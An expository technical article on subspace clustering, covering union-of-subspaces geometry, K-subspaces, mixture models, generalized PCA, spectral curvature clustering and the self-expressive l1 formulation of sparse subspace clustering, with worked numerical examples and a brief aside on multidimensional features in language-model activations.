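# Sparse subspace clustering and union-of-subspaces models

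## Data on a union of subspaces and the clustering problem

Subspace clustering sorts data points into groups that each lie in or near their own low-dimensional subspace (a line, a plane or the equivalent in more dimensions) of a much larger space. The underlying model, a union of subspaces, extends principal component analysis (PCA), which fits a single subspace to the whole data set. The standard examples come from computer vision, where the tracks of points on one moving object, or photographs of one face under changing light, roughly fit the model. *Robust subspace clustering* (Soltanolkotabi, Elhamifar and Candès, 2013) gives an example from biology, gene expression in many cancer cell lines of unknown tumour type, where the readings for each type may span their own subspace.

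Ehsan Elhamifar and René Vidal introduced sparse subspace clustering for this task in 2009. Their method writes each point as a combination of a few other points (self-expression), then clusters the graph that links each point to the points in its combination.

### What is given and what is unknown

The input is a $D \times N$ matrix $X$ whose columns are the $N$ data points. The points lie in a union of $n$ subspaces $S_1, \dots, S_n$ with dimensions $d_1, \dots, d_n$, all much smaller than $D$. *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2012) defines the problem as finding, from $X$ alone, the number of subspaces, their dimensions, a basis for each, and which subspace each point belongs to.

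If the labels were known, one could run PCA on each group to find its dimension and basis. One could also assign each point to the closest subspace if the bases were known. Running PCA on all the unlabelled data does not solve the problem, because a union of small subspaces can span a large space. Ten planes in general position span 20 dimensions, so if $D = 20$ the data matrix has full rank and PCA cannot reduce the dimension without losing information, even though two coordinates are enough to locate any point within its own plane.

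$N$ separate lines, one through each point, fit any data set, and so does a single subspace spanned by all the points, but neither answer is useful. The problem only makes sense if there are few subspaces, of low dimension, with enough points on each. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues measure "enough" by the sampling density, the number of points on a subspace divided by its dimension. Below a density of one, the points cannot span their own subspace, and no algorithm can recover it. Li, You and Vidal (2016), in *Structured Sparse Subspace Clustering*, also assume that each point lies in only one subspace. Without that assumption, a point where two subspaces cross would have two correct labels.

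In data mining, "subspace clustering" usually refers to a different problem, the search for clusters in subsets of the original coordinates. For example, a group of newborns might have similar values on three blood tests and differ freely on the other forty. Algorithms such as CLIQUE look for such groups by cutting the coordinate axes into a grid and joining dense cells. Rotating the whole data set generally destroys these clusters because they depend on particular coordinates, but it turns a union of subspaces into another union of subspaces with the same groups and angles.

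### Arrangements of subspaces

A linear subspace contains all sums and multiples of its members, so it passes through the origin, and any two linear subspaces share at least that point. The difficulty of clustering depends largely on how much more they share.

Subspaces are independent if their dimensions add up to the dimension of their joint span. The three coordinate axes of ordinary space are independent because their dimensions add up to 3 and they span 3 dimensions. Three different lines through the origin of a plane are not independent, because their dimensions also add up to 3 but they span only 2 dimensions. Subspaces are disjoint if every pair meets only at the origin, as these three lines do. Independent subspaces are always disjoint, but the lines in the plane show that the converse is false.

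The distinction between independent and disjoint subspaces matters for methods that express points through other points. If the three lines in the plane run along $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, they are pairwise disjoint, but the point $(1,1)$ is the sum of a point on each of the other two lines, so such a method can fail. When subspaces are independent, no nonzero point in one is a combination of points from the rest. However, a 100-dimensional space has room for at most 20 independent subspaces of dimension 5, while it can hold any number of pairwise disjoint ones.

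Subspaces are intersecting if they share more than the origin. Two planes in three-dimensional space always share at least a line, because $2 + 2 > 3$.

Many data sets lie on affine subspaces, which are linear subspaces shifted away from the origin: $A = x_0 + S$ for some point $x_0$ and linear subspace $S$. One can treat a $d$-dimensional affine subspace as part of the $(d+1)$-dimensional linear subspace that contains both it and the origin, but this can make different groups indistinguishable. Elhamifar and Vidal give the example of the lines $x = -1$ and $x = +1$ in the plane, which both have the entire plane as their linear span. Appending a coordinate equal to 1 to every point fixes this, because the lines then span two different planes in three-dimensional space that share only the $y$-axis.

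You, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Is an Affine Constraint Needed for Affine Subspace Clustering?*, set out the matching vocabulary. Two affine subspaces are affinely disjoint if they have no common point and no common direction. For two lines in three-dimensional space that means skew lines, neither parallel nor crossing. (The lines $x = \pm 1$ are parallel, which is why their extended planes still overlap.) A collection is affinely independent if

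$$\dim(\text{affine span of the union}) + 1 = \sum_\ell d_\ell + n,$$

and You and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the linear subspaces one gets by appending the extra coordinate are independent. For a pair of skew lines both sides equal 4; for a pair of parallel lines the left side is only 3. The condition needs room: $D$ must be at least $\sum_\ell d_\ell + n - 1$, so a hundred affine subspaces of dimension 3 require at least 399 dimensions.

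### Principal angles and subspace affinity

Two planes can be disjoint and still nearly coincide. Principal angles measure how close two subspaces are. The smallest principal angle between $S$ and $S'$ is the smallest angle between a nonzero vector of $S$ and a nonzero vector of $S'$. Each later angle is defined the same way, using only vectors orthogonal to the pairs already found, until there are as many angles as the dimension of the smaller subspace. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $U^\top V$.

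Subspace affinity condenses the angles into a single number. Soltanolkotabi and Candès (2011), in *A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers*, define it as

$$\mathrm{aff}(S, S') = \sqrt{\cos^2\theta^{(1)} + \cos^2\theta^{(2)} + \cdots}.$$

The affinity between two subspaces is 0 when they are orthogonal. It reaches its maximum, the square root of the smaller dimension, when one subspace contains the other. The later paper by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues divides by this maximum, so its affinity is at most 1.

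For example, let $S$ be the plane in $\mathbb{R}^4$ with basis $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$, and let $S'$ be the plane with basis $(0.866, 0, 0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5, 0, 0.866)$. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are these two bases, $U^\top V$ is diagonal with entries 0.866 and 0.5, so the principal angles are 30° and 60°. The affinity is $\sqrt{0.75 + 0.25} = 1$, out of a possible $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$, or 0.71 on the normalised scale.

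If we replace $S'$ by the plane spanned by $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,0)$, which shares a line with $S$ and is otherwise perpendicular to it, the principal angles become 0° and 90°. The smallest angle is now zero, its worst possible value, but the affinity is still exactly 1. A guarantee in terms of one measure may therefore cover arrangements that a guarantee in terms of the other excludes. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues prefer the affinity because it depends on how much the subspaces share, whereas the smallest angle is zero for any nontrivial intersection, whatever its dimension.

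Many papers also use "affinity matrix" for the table of similarities between individual data points. Calling this table the "similarity graph" avoids confusion with the affinity of two subspaces.

### Why K-means and nearest neighbours fail

K-means, the most familiar clustering algorithm, places $K$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. It works well when clusters are compact blobs. But points in a subspace, as Elhamifar and Vidal note, can be distributed in any way and need not gather around a centre. Suppose 20 points lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, at $\pm 0.1, \pm 0.2, \dots, \pm 1$, and 20 more lie at the same positions on the vertical axis. Both groups have their mean at the origin, so their true centres coincide. Two distinct centres divide the plane along a straight line, and no straight line separates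 these two groups, so K-means mixes them wherever it starts.

Linking each point to its nearest neighbours is meant to form a chain along each line from end to end, but near the crossing it also links points on different lines. The three nearest neighbours of $(0.9, 0)$, which is far from the crossing, all lie on the horizontal axis. Those of $(0.1, 0)$ are $(0.2, 0)$, $(0, 0.1)$ and $(0, -0.1)$, and the last two belong to the other group. These false links join the two lines into one connected piece.

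Scaling every point to unit length removes the crowding near the origin, but does not help when the subspaces share a direction. Two planes that meet in a line become two great circles on a sphere, which still cross. The angle between two points is also an unreliable guide to whether they belong to the same subspace. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues point out that for random unit vectors, one from each subspace, the mean squared inner product is proportional to the squared affinity. For the planes with principal angles of 30° and 60°, this mean is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for two random vectors from the same plane. The averages differ, but any single pair can easily be misleading, since perpendicular vectors in the same plane have an inner product of zero.

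### Spectral clustering

What remains useful is the idea of a graph. If one can somehow link points mostly to others from their own subspace, spectral clustering will turn the links into labels. It takes a similarity graph, with a node for each data point and a non-negative weight $w_{ij}$ on the edge between points $i$ and $j$, and looks for groups with heavy edges inside and light edges between. The usual version in this field is one that von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, credits to Ng, Jordan and Weiss:

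1. Add up the weights at each node to get its degree, $g_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$, and put the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix $G$.
2. Form the normalised Laplacian $L_{\text{sym}} = I - G^{-1/2} W G^{-1/2}$, where $W$ is the matrix of weights.
3. Compute the eigenvectors that belong to its $n$ smallest eigenvalues, the "bottom" eigenvectors, and set them side by side as the columns of an $N \times n$ matrix.
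4. Scale each row of that matrix to unit length. Row $i$ is now a new set of coordinates for data point $i$.
5. Run K-means on the rows.

The reason it works is easiest to see from the unnormalised Laplacian $L = G - W$. For any assignment of a number $f_i$ to each node,

$$f^\top L f = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} (f_i - f_j)^2.$$

Suppose $f$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. Then the left side is zero, and since no term on the right can be negative, every term must be zero. So $f_i = f_j$ whenever an edge joins $i$ and $j$, and by following edges, we see that $f$ is constant on each connected component, a set of nodes connected to each other by paths, with no edges to other nodes. Conversely, any $f$ that is constant on each component makes the sum zero. There are as many independent vectors of this kind as components, so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of connected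 components.

The same count holds for $L_{\text{sym}}$, whose zero eigenvectors carry an extra factor $\sqrt{g_i}$ at each node, which step 4 removes. In a graph with two components, all rows from one component then become the same unit vector, and all rows from the other become a unit vector orthogonal to it. K-means can easily separate these two groups of rows, even though it failed on the original points.

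Real graphs have some edges between groups. If these are weak, the smallest eigenvalues are near zero rather than all exactly zero, and the rows form tight clumps instead of single points. Soltanolkotabi and Candès use this to estimate the number of subspaces. They sort the eigenvalues, find the largest jump, and count the eigenvalues below it. Eigenvalues of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.45 and upwards would suggest three subspaces. Li and colleagues describe the procedure as a search for the cut that minimises the total weight of the edges between separated points. Trying every labelling would take far too long, so spectral clustering lets the labels take continuous values, solves that easier problem using the eigenvectors, and converts the result to discrete labels with K-means.

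The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of connected components in the graph, which may differ from the number of subspaces. If the points of one plane split into two components, the algorithm cannot determine that they belong together.

### The question about language models

A language model computes a vector of internal values, called an activation, for each token (a word or part of a word) at each layer. Researchers try to split activations into features, the properties of the text that the model represents. A major obstacle is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions and adds several of them together in one activation. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a learned dictionary that rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few directions out of many. Each unit of the dictionary, called a latent, has a fixed decoder direction and an activity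 that depends on the input. One direction is enough for a feature that is simply more or less present, but not for a multidimensional feature, which takes values in a space of two or more dimensions and does not split into simpler independent features. For example, if a model places the days of the week around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, the circle needs a plane, and an SAE may spread that plane over several latents without showing that they belong together. Since a plane is a subspace, subspace clustering of the raw activations might find it without an SAE. But the union-of-subspaces model puts each point in one subspace, while superposition adds many features into each point, so this clustering may not reveal such features.

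## Subspace clustering before self-expression

Methods before self-expression differ mainly in how they handle not knowing the labels or the subspaces. K-subspaces and mixture models start from a guess and improve the labels and the subspaces in turn. Generalized PCA describes all the subspaces at once with polynomials, and spectral curvature clustering tests small groups of points for flatness.

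### K-subspaces

K-subspaces is K-means with subspaces in place of centres. The user supplies the data, the number of subspaces $n$ and the dimension of each. The algorithm looks for clusters $\mathcal{C}_1, \dots, \mathcal{C}_n$ and orthonormal bases $U_1, \dots, U_n$ that minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}_k} \| x_i - U_k U_k^\top x_i \|^2.$$

Since $U_k U_k^\top x_i$ is the projection of $x_i$ onto subspace $k$, this is the total squared distance from the points to their assigned subspaces. The steps are:

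1. Draw $n$ random subspaces of the chosen dimensions.
2. Assign each point to the nearest subspace.
3. Refit each subspace by PCA, without subtracting the mean: its new basis is the top $d_k$ eigenvectors of $\sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}_k} x_i x_i^\top$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

The output is a label for each point and a basis for each subspace. Neither step can increase the objective, and there are only finitely many ways to divide the points, so the algorithm always stops. The computation per round grows only linearly with the number of points. *Convergence and Recovery Guarantees of the K-Subspaces Method for Subspace Clustering* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports average running times of 9 seconds for K-subspaces and 1,218 seconds for sparse subspace clustering on USPS, a data set of handwritten digits.

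The objective is sensible. Lipor, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Subspace Clustering using Ensembles of K-Subspaces*, point out that it is zero for a perfect fit, and that on noise-free data the best solution does not depend on how close the subspaces are. But even getting within a constant factor of the minimum is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known efficient algorithm always does it.

A small example shows how the algorithm gets stuck. Take the planes $z = 0$ and $x = 0$, with the points $(2, \pm 1, 0)$ and $(1, \pm 2, 0)$ on the first and $(0, \pm 1, 2)$ and $(0, \pm 2, 1)$ on the second. Suppose the first assignment splits the eight points by the sign of $y$, so that each cluster holds two points from each plane. PCA then fits planes with normals of about $(1, -0.92, 1)$ and $(1, 0.92, 1)$. The point $(2, 1, 0)$ is 0.64 away from its own cluster's plane and 1.73 away from the other,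 and every other point is also closer to its own cluster's plane. The algorithm therefore stops with an objective of 2.63, although the correct clustering has an objective of zero.

Minimizing the objective cannot determine the dimensions either, because a larger subspace never fits worse, and at dimension $D$ the error is zero for any labelling. If the dimensions differ, knowing the list of them is not enough, since the user does not know which dimension belongs to which cluster. Wang and colleagues choose each cluster's dimension again in every round, using the largest drop between consecutive eigenvalues in step 3. For example, eigenvalues of 9, 8, 0.3 and 0.2 would give a dimension of 2. The user then needs to supply only an upper limit on the dimensions.

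The traditional remedy for bad starts is to run K-subspaces many times and keep the result with the lowest objective. Lipor and colleagues instead combine the runs. They count how often each pair of points lands in the same cluster, keep the largest counts for each point, and apply spectral clustering to the resulting graph. On 400 noise-free points from four 3-dimensional subspaces of a 100-dimensional space, the clustering error (the share of wrong labels under the best matching of clusters to true groups) was 61% with one run, 25% with five and 0% with fifty. They also prove that the method can recover the right clusters, but the proof covers only the first round of K-subspaces, in which the pair counts are close to an increasing function of the absolute inner products between points.

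Wang and colleagues analyse the full run of K-subspaces, assuming noise-free points spread uniformly over the unit sphere of each subspace and a normalised affinity of at most 1/2. If the first assignment is close enough to the truth, the algorithm finds the exact clustering with high probability in a number of rounds that grows like $\log\log N$. The guarantees they survey for other methods, including sparse subspace clustering, require the affinity to shrink like $1/\sqrt{\log N}$ as the data set grows.

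However, "close enough" is a strict requirement. For two groups of equal size and dimension with an affinity of 1/2, their theorem allows about one wrong label per 800 points. To get such a start, they link points whose absolute inner product exceeds a threshold and apply a version of spectral clustering to this graph. They prove that the resulting share of wrong labels falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\log N}$, which is extremely slow. Unless the unstated constant in this bound is tiny, it guarantees a close enough start only for astronomically large data sets.

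The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. In tests with three, six and nine subspaces of 25 to 30 dimensions, each pair sharing at least six dimensions, K-subspaces with this initialisation found the correct clusters within ten rounds, while a random start got stuck on one of the data sets. *Scalable Iterative Algorithm for Robust Subspace Clustering* (2015) instead takes its starting centres from the data points, for a variant of K-subspaces that sums unsquared distances. Its proof follows the one for K-means++, a popular way to initialise K-means.

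### Mixtures of probabilistic PCA and of factor analyzers

K-subspaces gives each point entirely to one subspace, even if the point is right next to a crossing. Mixture models use probabilities instead. They assume that a random process generated each point: it picked component $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, drew a vector $z$ of $r$ independent standard normal numbers, called factors, and computed

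$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon.$$

The centroid $\mu_k$ is the centre of the component, so its points lie near an affine subspace. The $D \times r$ matrix $W_k$ contains the loadings. Its $j$-th column is the change in $x$ when the $j$-th factor increases by one, and together the columns span the directions in which the component extends. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is Gaussian noise. Probabilistic PCA assumes the same noise variance in every direction, whereas factor analysis allows a different variance for each of the $D$ coordinates and collects them in a diagonal matrix $\Psi$. In both cases, the points of component $k$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance

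$$C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi.$$

By Bayes' rule, the probability that component $k$ generated a given point is

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal density. This is the posterior responsibility of component $k$ for $x$. Suppose two equally likely components are centred at the origin of a plane, one with loading $(1,0)$ and the other with loading $(0,1)$, and the noise variance is 0.01. The first component's responsibility for the point $(1, 0.1)$ is almost exactly 1. For $(0.1, 0.05)$, near the crossing, it is only 0.59. K-subspaces would assign both points to the horizontal line and give no hint that the second assignment is doubtful.

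The model also estimates where a point lies within a component. If component $k$ generated $x$, the posterior mean of the factors is

$$\hat z_k = (I + W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} W_k)^{-1} W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} (x - \mu_k).$$

This is similar to projecting $x - \mu_k$ onto the loadings, except that noisy coordinates count for less and the result shrinks towards zero.

Expectation-maximisation (EM) fits the model by alternating between two steps, much like K-subspaces. The E-step computes the responsibilities and the posterior distribution of the factors from the current parameters. The M-step sets each $\pi_k$ to the average responsibility of component $k$, re-estimates $\mu_k$ and $W_k$ by regressing the points on their estimated factors, with the responsibilities as weights, and estimates the noise variances from the residuals. The likelihood of the data never decreases between iterations. EM returns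 the parameters and the responsibilities, and assigning each point to the component with the largest responsibility gives hard labels. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) instead fits factor analyzers to language-model activations by gradient descent.

The individual columns of $W_k$ have no fixed meaning. For any orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates or reflects the factors,

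$$(W_k Q)(W_k Q)^\top = W_k Q Q^\top W_k^\top = W_k W_k^\top,$$

so $W_k$ and $W_k Q$ give the same covariance, and no amount of data can distinguish them. For example, the loadings $(3,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ fit exactly as well as $(2.12, 0.71, 0)$ and $(-2.12, 0.71, 0)$. Both pairs span the same plane. This is why Shafran and colleagues treat the span of $W_k$, rather than any single loading, as the meaningful object. Strictly speaking, $W_k W_k^\top$ also fixes how widely the points spread in each direction of the span (here, three times as far along the first axis as along the second). One could use the directions of greatest spread as axes, but that is a convention, and nothing guarantees that they match separate causes in the data.

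Elhamifar and Vidal list similar drawbacks for mixtures of probabilistic PCA and K-subspaces: the user generally has to know the number and dimensions of the subspaces, and the result depends on the starting point. The methods share these drawbacks because K-subspaces is a limiting case of the mixtures. If all centroids are zero and all dimensions equal, then as a common noise variance goes to zero, the distance to the subspace dominates the density, and the responsibilities become the hard assignments of K-subspaces. Mixtures also assume that the points within each subspace have a Gaussian distribution. A ring of points in a plane violates this assumption, because the fitted Gaussian is densest at the ring's empty centre. K-subspaces avoids this problem because it uses only distances from the plane.

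### Generalized PCA

Generalized PCA avoids the initial guess. Vidal, Ma and Sastry (2012), in *Generalized Principal Component Analysis (GPCA)*, a paper that first appeared in 2005, start from the observation that a product is zero whenever one of its factors is zero. The line $y = x$ satisfies $x - y = 0$, and the line $y = -x$ satisfies $x + y = 0$. Every point on either line therefore satisfies

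$$(x - y)(x + y) = x^2 - y^2 = 0,$$

whichever line it belongs to, so one can fit this equation without any labels.

Fitting the polynomial requires only linear algebra. Any pair of lines through the origin of the plane has an equation of the form $c_1 x^2 + c_2 xy + c_3 y^2 = 0$, which is linear in the unknown coefficients. The data point $(1,1)$ gives $c_1 + c_2 + c_3 = 0$, and $(1,-1)$ gives $c_1 - c_2 + c_3 = 0$. So $c_2 = 0$ and $c_3 = -c_1$, and the polynomial is $x^2 - y^2$ up to scale.

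The gradient of $x^2 - y^2$, which is $(2x, -2y)$, then separates the lines. At $(1,1)$ it equals $(2,-2)$, a normal to the line $y = x$. At $(1,-1)$ it equals $(2,2)$, a normal to the line $y = -x$, so one point on each line is enough to find both.

For $n$ subspaces of a $D$-dimensional space, the polynomials have degree $n$, and there may be several of them. The $z$-axis and the plane $z = 0$, for instance, are together the set where both $xz$ and $yz$ vanish. At $(0,0,1)$ the two gradients are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. Two independent normals in three dimensions leave a subspace of dimension 1, so the point lies on a line. At $(1,1,0)$ both gradients are $(0,0,1)$, which leaves a plane. The method thus finds the dimensions by itself, even when they differ. The full algorithm takes the data and $n$ as input and works as follows:

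1. Compute all monomials of degree $n$ for every data point, and find the combinations that vanish on all the points.
2. Choose a data point close to one of the subspaces and away from the others, using an estimate of distance based on the polynomials and their gradients.
3. Apply PCA to the gradients at that point to get the normals of its subspace.
4. Divide that subspace out of the polynomials, and return to step 2 for the next one. Dividing $x^2 - y^2$ by $x - y$ leaves $x + y$, which vanishes only on the second line.
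5. Assign every point to the nearest of the subspaces found.

The main weakness is the cost of step 1. The number of monomials of degree $n$ in $D$ variables is

$$\binom{n + D - 1}{D - 1},$$

which for ten subspaces in ten dimensions is $\binom{19}{9} = 92{,}378$. The method has to find that many coefficients, and by Vidal and colleagues' count it needs at least 92,377 points in general position to do so. They reduce the problem by first projecting the data onto a space with one dimension more than the largest subspace. Almost any such projection preserves the number and dimensions of the subspaces. Ten planes would then need only three dimensions and 66 monomials. But the projection may bring the planes much closer together, and with noisy data Vidal and colleagues leave open how to choose a good one.

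Noise also complicates the polynomial fit, because usually no polynomial of degree $n$ vanishes exactly at all the noisy points, and the user has to decide how small an error counts as zero. For subspaces of dimension $D - 1$, the least-squares fit minimises the product of each point's squared distances to all the subspaces, rather than its squared distance to the nearest one. Points far from the other subspaces therefore carry more weight than points near a crossing. At the crossing, the gradient often vanishes and gives no normal, as $(2x, -2y)$ does at the origin.

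If $n$ is unknown, one can estimate it as the lowest degree at which some polynomial vanishes on the data, but this can underestimate $n$ when the subspaces differ in dimension. For example, the $x$-axis, the $y$-axis and the plane $x + y = 0$ are three subspaces, but the degree-two polynomial $z(x + y)$ vanishes on all of them because the plane $z = 0$ contains both axes. Vidal and colleagues address this by running the method again inside each subspace it finds, which would split the plane $z = 0$ into the two axes.

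In tests on four random planes in three dimensions, K-subspaces and EM with a single random start made errors even without noise. Starting them from the generalized PCA solution cut the error roughly in half and the number of K-subspaces iterations to about a third. Low-dimensional problems like these suit generalized PCA best because they involve few monomials.

### Spectral curvature clustering

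Spectral clustering needs a similarity between pairs of points, but any two points lie on a line, so a pair gives no information about flatness. More generally, any $d + 1$ points lie on a common $d$-dimensional affine subspace. Spectral curvature clustering therefore compares points in groups of $d + 2$, the smallest groups that can fail to lie on one.

Its measure of flatness is the polar curvature, which Chen and Lerman (2008), in *Foundations of a Multi-way Spectral Clustering Framework for Hybrid Linear Modeling*, define for $d + 2$ distinct points as

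$$c_p = \mathrm{diam} \cdot \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d+2} \left( \frac{(d+1)!\, V}{\prod_{j \neq i} \|z_j - z_i\|} \right)^2}.$$

Here $V$ is the volume of the simplex whose corners are the points (a triangle for three points, a tetrahedron for four), and $\mathrm{diam}$ is the largest distance between any two points. When the points lie on a $d$-dimensional affine subspace, the volume is zero and so is the curvature. For lines ($d = 1$), each fraction is the sine of an angle of the triangle. The points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$ have curvature 0, while $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have curvature $\sqrt2 \cdot \sqrt{1 + 0.5 + 0.5} = 2$.

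The algorithm takes the data, the number of subspaces, their common dimension $d$ and a scale $\sigma$. It gives each group of $d + 2$ points the similarity $e^{-c_p/\sigma}$, which is 1 for a perfectly flat group and close to 0 for a strongly curved one. To get from groups to pairs, it fills a matrix $A$ with one row for each point and one column for each choice of $d + 1$ points. The entry $A_{iT}$ is the similarity of the group formed by point $i$ and the points in $T$. The weight between points $i$ and $j$ is then

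$$w_{ij} = \sum_T A_{iT} A_{jT},$$

so two points get a large weight if they form flat groups with the same companions. Spectral clustering of these weights produces the labels.

The full matrix $A$ is far too large for most data sets. With 400 points and $d = 3$, it has $400^5$ entries, about ten trillion. *Spectral Curvature Clustering (SCC)* (Chen and Lerman, 2008) makes the method practical by using only a sample of the columns. The algorithm draws sets of $d + 1$ points at random, clusters the data with the resulting weights, then draws new sets from within the clusters and repeats. Time and storage then grow only linearly with the number of points. In *Motion Segmentation by SCC on the Hopkins 155 Database* (2009), SCC had the lowest error on video data of the affine methods compared.

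Sampling makes the method depend on a good start again. A column is most useful when its $d + 1$ points all come from one subspace, and with $n$ equally large groups the probability of this is about $1/n^d$. That is 1 in 64 for four subspaces of dimension 3, but only 1 in 100,000 for ten subspaces of dimension 5. *Kernel Spectral Curvature Clustering (KSCC)* (2009), which extends the method to curved surfaces, notes that the first sample may be critical for the same reason. Groups can also have more than $d + 2$ points. According to *Spectral clustering based on local linear approximations* (2010), these larger groups tolerate weaker separation between clusters and sparser sampling, but the number of possible groups then grows even faster.

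Subspaces of unequal dimension are another difficulty. Chen and Lerman suggest using the largest dimension for all of them. But if the data contain a line and a plane, so that $d = 2$, any three points on the line lie in a common plane with any fourth point. These groups of four increase the weights between points on the line and points off it.

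## The sparse subspace clustering algorithm

Sparse subspace clustering does not require an initial guess at the clusters or prior knowledge of their dimensions. Elhamifar and Vidal tested it on 167 video sequences in a short 2009 paper and published the full version in 2013.

### Self-expression

In a subspace of dimension $d$, any $d$ vectors in general position form a basis. A data point in that subspace is therefore a combination of $d$ other data points from the same subspace, as long as the data contain enough of them. In symbols,

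$$x_i = X c_i, \qquad c_{ii} = 0,$$

where $c_i$ is a column of $N$ weights, one for each data point. The entry $c_{ji}$ is the weight of point $j$ in the expression of point $i$. Set side by side, the columns form the coefficient matrix $C$, and the equations for all the points become $X = XC$ with a zero diagonal.

These equations usually have infinitely many solutions, many of which combine points from different subspaces. Suppose a point lies in a 5-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space. Five other linearly independent points from its own subspace can express it, but so can any 100 linearly independent points in the data. Solutions that mix subspaces typically need far more points, so a solution with few nonzero weights is likely to stay within the right subspace. If this holds for every point, $C$ is subspace-preserving, meaning that whenever $c_{ji} \neq 0$, points $i$ and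 $j$ lie in the same subspace (Hashemi and Vikalo, 2017, *Accelerated Sparse Subspace Clustering*).

A more common way to get sparse combinations is to learn a dictionary, a set of new vectors that can express all the data. Dyer, Goldstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Self-Expressive Decompositions for Matrix Approximation and Clustering* that a learned vector often mixes points from different low-dimensional structures, which makes the clusters worse. In self-expression, the data points are the dictionary, so each nonzero weight links two data points. The drawback is that this requires an $N \times N$ matrix of weights.

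### From counting weights to the $\ell_1$ program

The most direct approach is to minimise $\|c_i\|_0$, the number of nonzero weights. This problem is NP-hard in general. With 1,000 data points and a 5-dimensional subspace, an exhaustive search would have to consider about eight trillion sets of five points for each point it wants to express. Elhamifar and Vidal replace the count with the sum of the absolute weights, the $\ell_1$ norm:

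$$\min_{c_i} \; \sum_j |c_{ji}| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i = X c_i, \;\; c_{ii} = 0.$$

This program is convex, so unlike the K-subspaces objective, it has no suboptimal local minima. Its solutions tend to be sparse, though not always the sparsest possible. Whether those solutions are subspace-preserving depends on the angles between the subspaces and on how the points are spread within them.

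Without the condition $c_{ii} = 0$, the program would express each point as itself, with a weight of 1. For points of unit length, no other combination has a smaller sum of absolute weights, because a combination of unit vectors is never longer than that sum. The solution would be the identity matrix, and the graph would have no edges between different points.

The $\ell_1$ norm favours sparse solutions more than a squared ($\ell_2$) penalty does. Splitting a weight of 1 into ten weights of 0.1 leaves the sum of absolute weights at 1 but reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.1. A squared penalty therefore spreads weight over every point that can contribute even a little. For example, if the data lie on three lines in the plane, along $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, we might express $u = (0.71, 0.71)$ using $-u$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The $\ell_1$ program uses only $-u$, with a weight of $-1$,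 because using the other two points instead would raise the sum of absolute weights from 1 to 1.41. The squared penalty gives $-u$ a weight of $-0.5$ and each of the other two points a weight of 0.35, which links $u$ to both of the wrong lines.

Elhamifar and Vidal show the same effect with ten points in each of three subspaces of three-dimensional space. For a point in one of the planes, the $\ell_1$ solution uses two other points from that plane. A squared penalty gives a less sparse solution, and a penalty on only the largest weight gives one that is less sparse still.

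The choice of solver also affects the clustering. Elhamifar and Vidal use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which repeatedly shrinks the weights and sets small ones to exactly zero. They report that it gives better results than general interior-point solvers, which typically return many small nonzero weights that make the spectral clustering worse. Hashemi and Vikalo call the interior-point version more accurate, though very slow even on fairly small problems. They add that ADMM tends to stop at a suboptimal solution, so by "more accurate" they probably mean closer to the minimum of the program, which does not necessarily give a better graph.

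### From weights to clusters

For linear subspaces, the whole algorithm is:

1. Scale every data point to unit length.
2. Solve the $\ell_1$ program for each point and collect the solutions in $C$.
3. Optionally, divide each column of $C$ by its largest absolute entry.
4. Build the similarity graph with weights $W = |C| + |C|^\top$.
5. Apply spectral clustering to the graph to get $n$ clusters.

The algorithm outputs a label for each point, and PCA on each group of points with the same label can recover the subspaces. For noisy data, step 2 uses a version of the program with error terms.

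Step 1 affects the solution but not which subspace a point belongs to. The optimization favors small weights, and a long vector needs only a small weight, so without scaling, a few long points could appear in the expressions of many others. Step 3 deals with a related problem when the lengths differ. Expressing a long point through short ones requires large weights, and spectral clustering prioritizes preserving the heaviest edges. Step 3 rescales each column so that its largest weight is 1.

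Step 4 takes absolute values because a weight of $-0.75$ is as strong a link as a weight of $0.75$, and spectral clustering needs non-negative weights. It adds the transpose because $C$ is generally not symmetric. Point $j$ may appear in the expression of point $i$ without the reverse being true, and the sum connects two points if either appears in the expression of the other. Elhamifar and Vidal found that requiring $C$ to be symmetric in the program itself made the optimisation more complex without improving the results.

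### An example with four points

Take four unit vectors in a plane:

$$p_1 = (1, 0), \quad p_2 = (0, 1), \quad p_3 = (0.6, 0.8), \quad p_4 = (0.8, 0.6).$$

Any two of the other three points can express $p_3$, so counting nonzero weights cannot decide between the pairs. Their $\ell_1$ costs do differ:

| Expression of $p_3$ | Cost |
|---|---|
| $0.75\,p_4 + 0.35\,p_2$ | 1.1 |
| $0.6\,p_1 + 0.8\,p_2$ | 1.4 |
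| $1.33\,p_4 - 0.47\,p_1$ | 1.8 |

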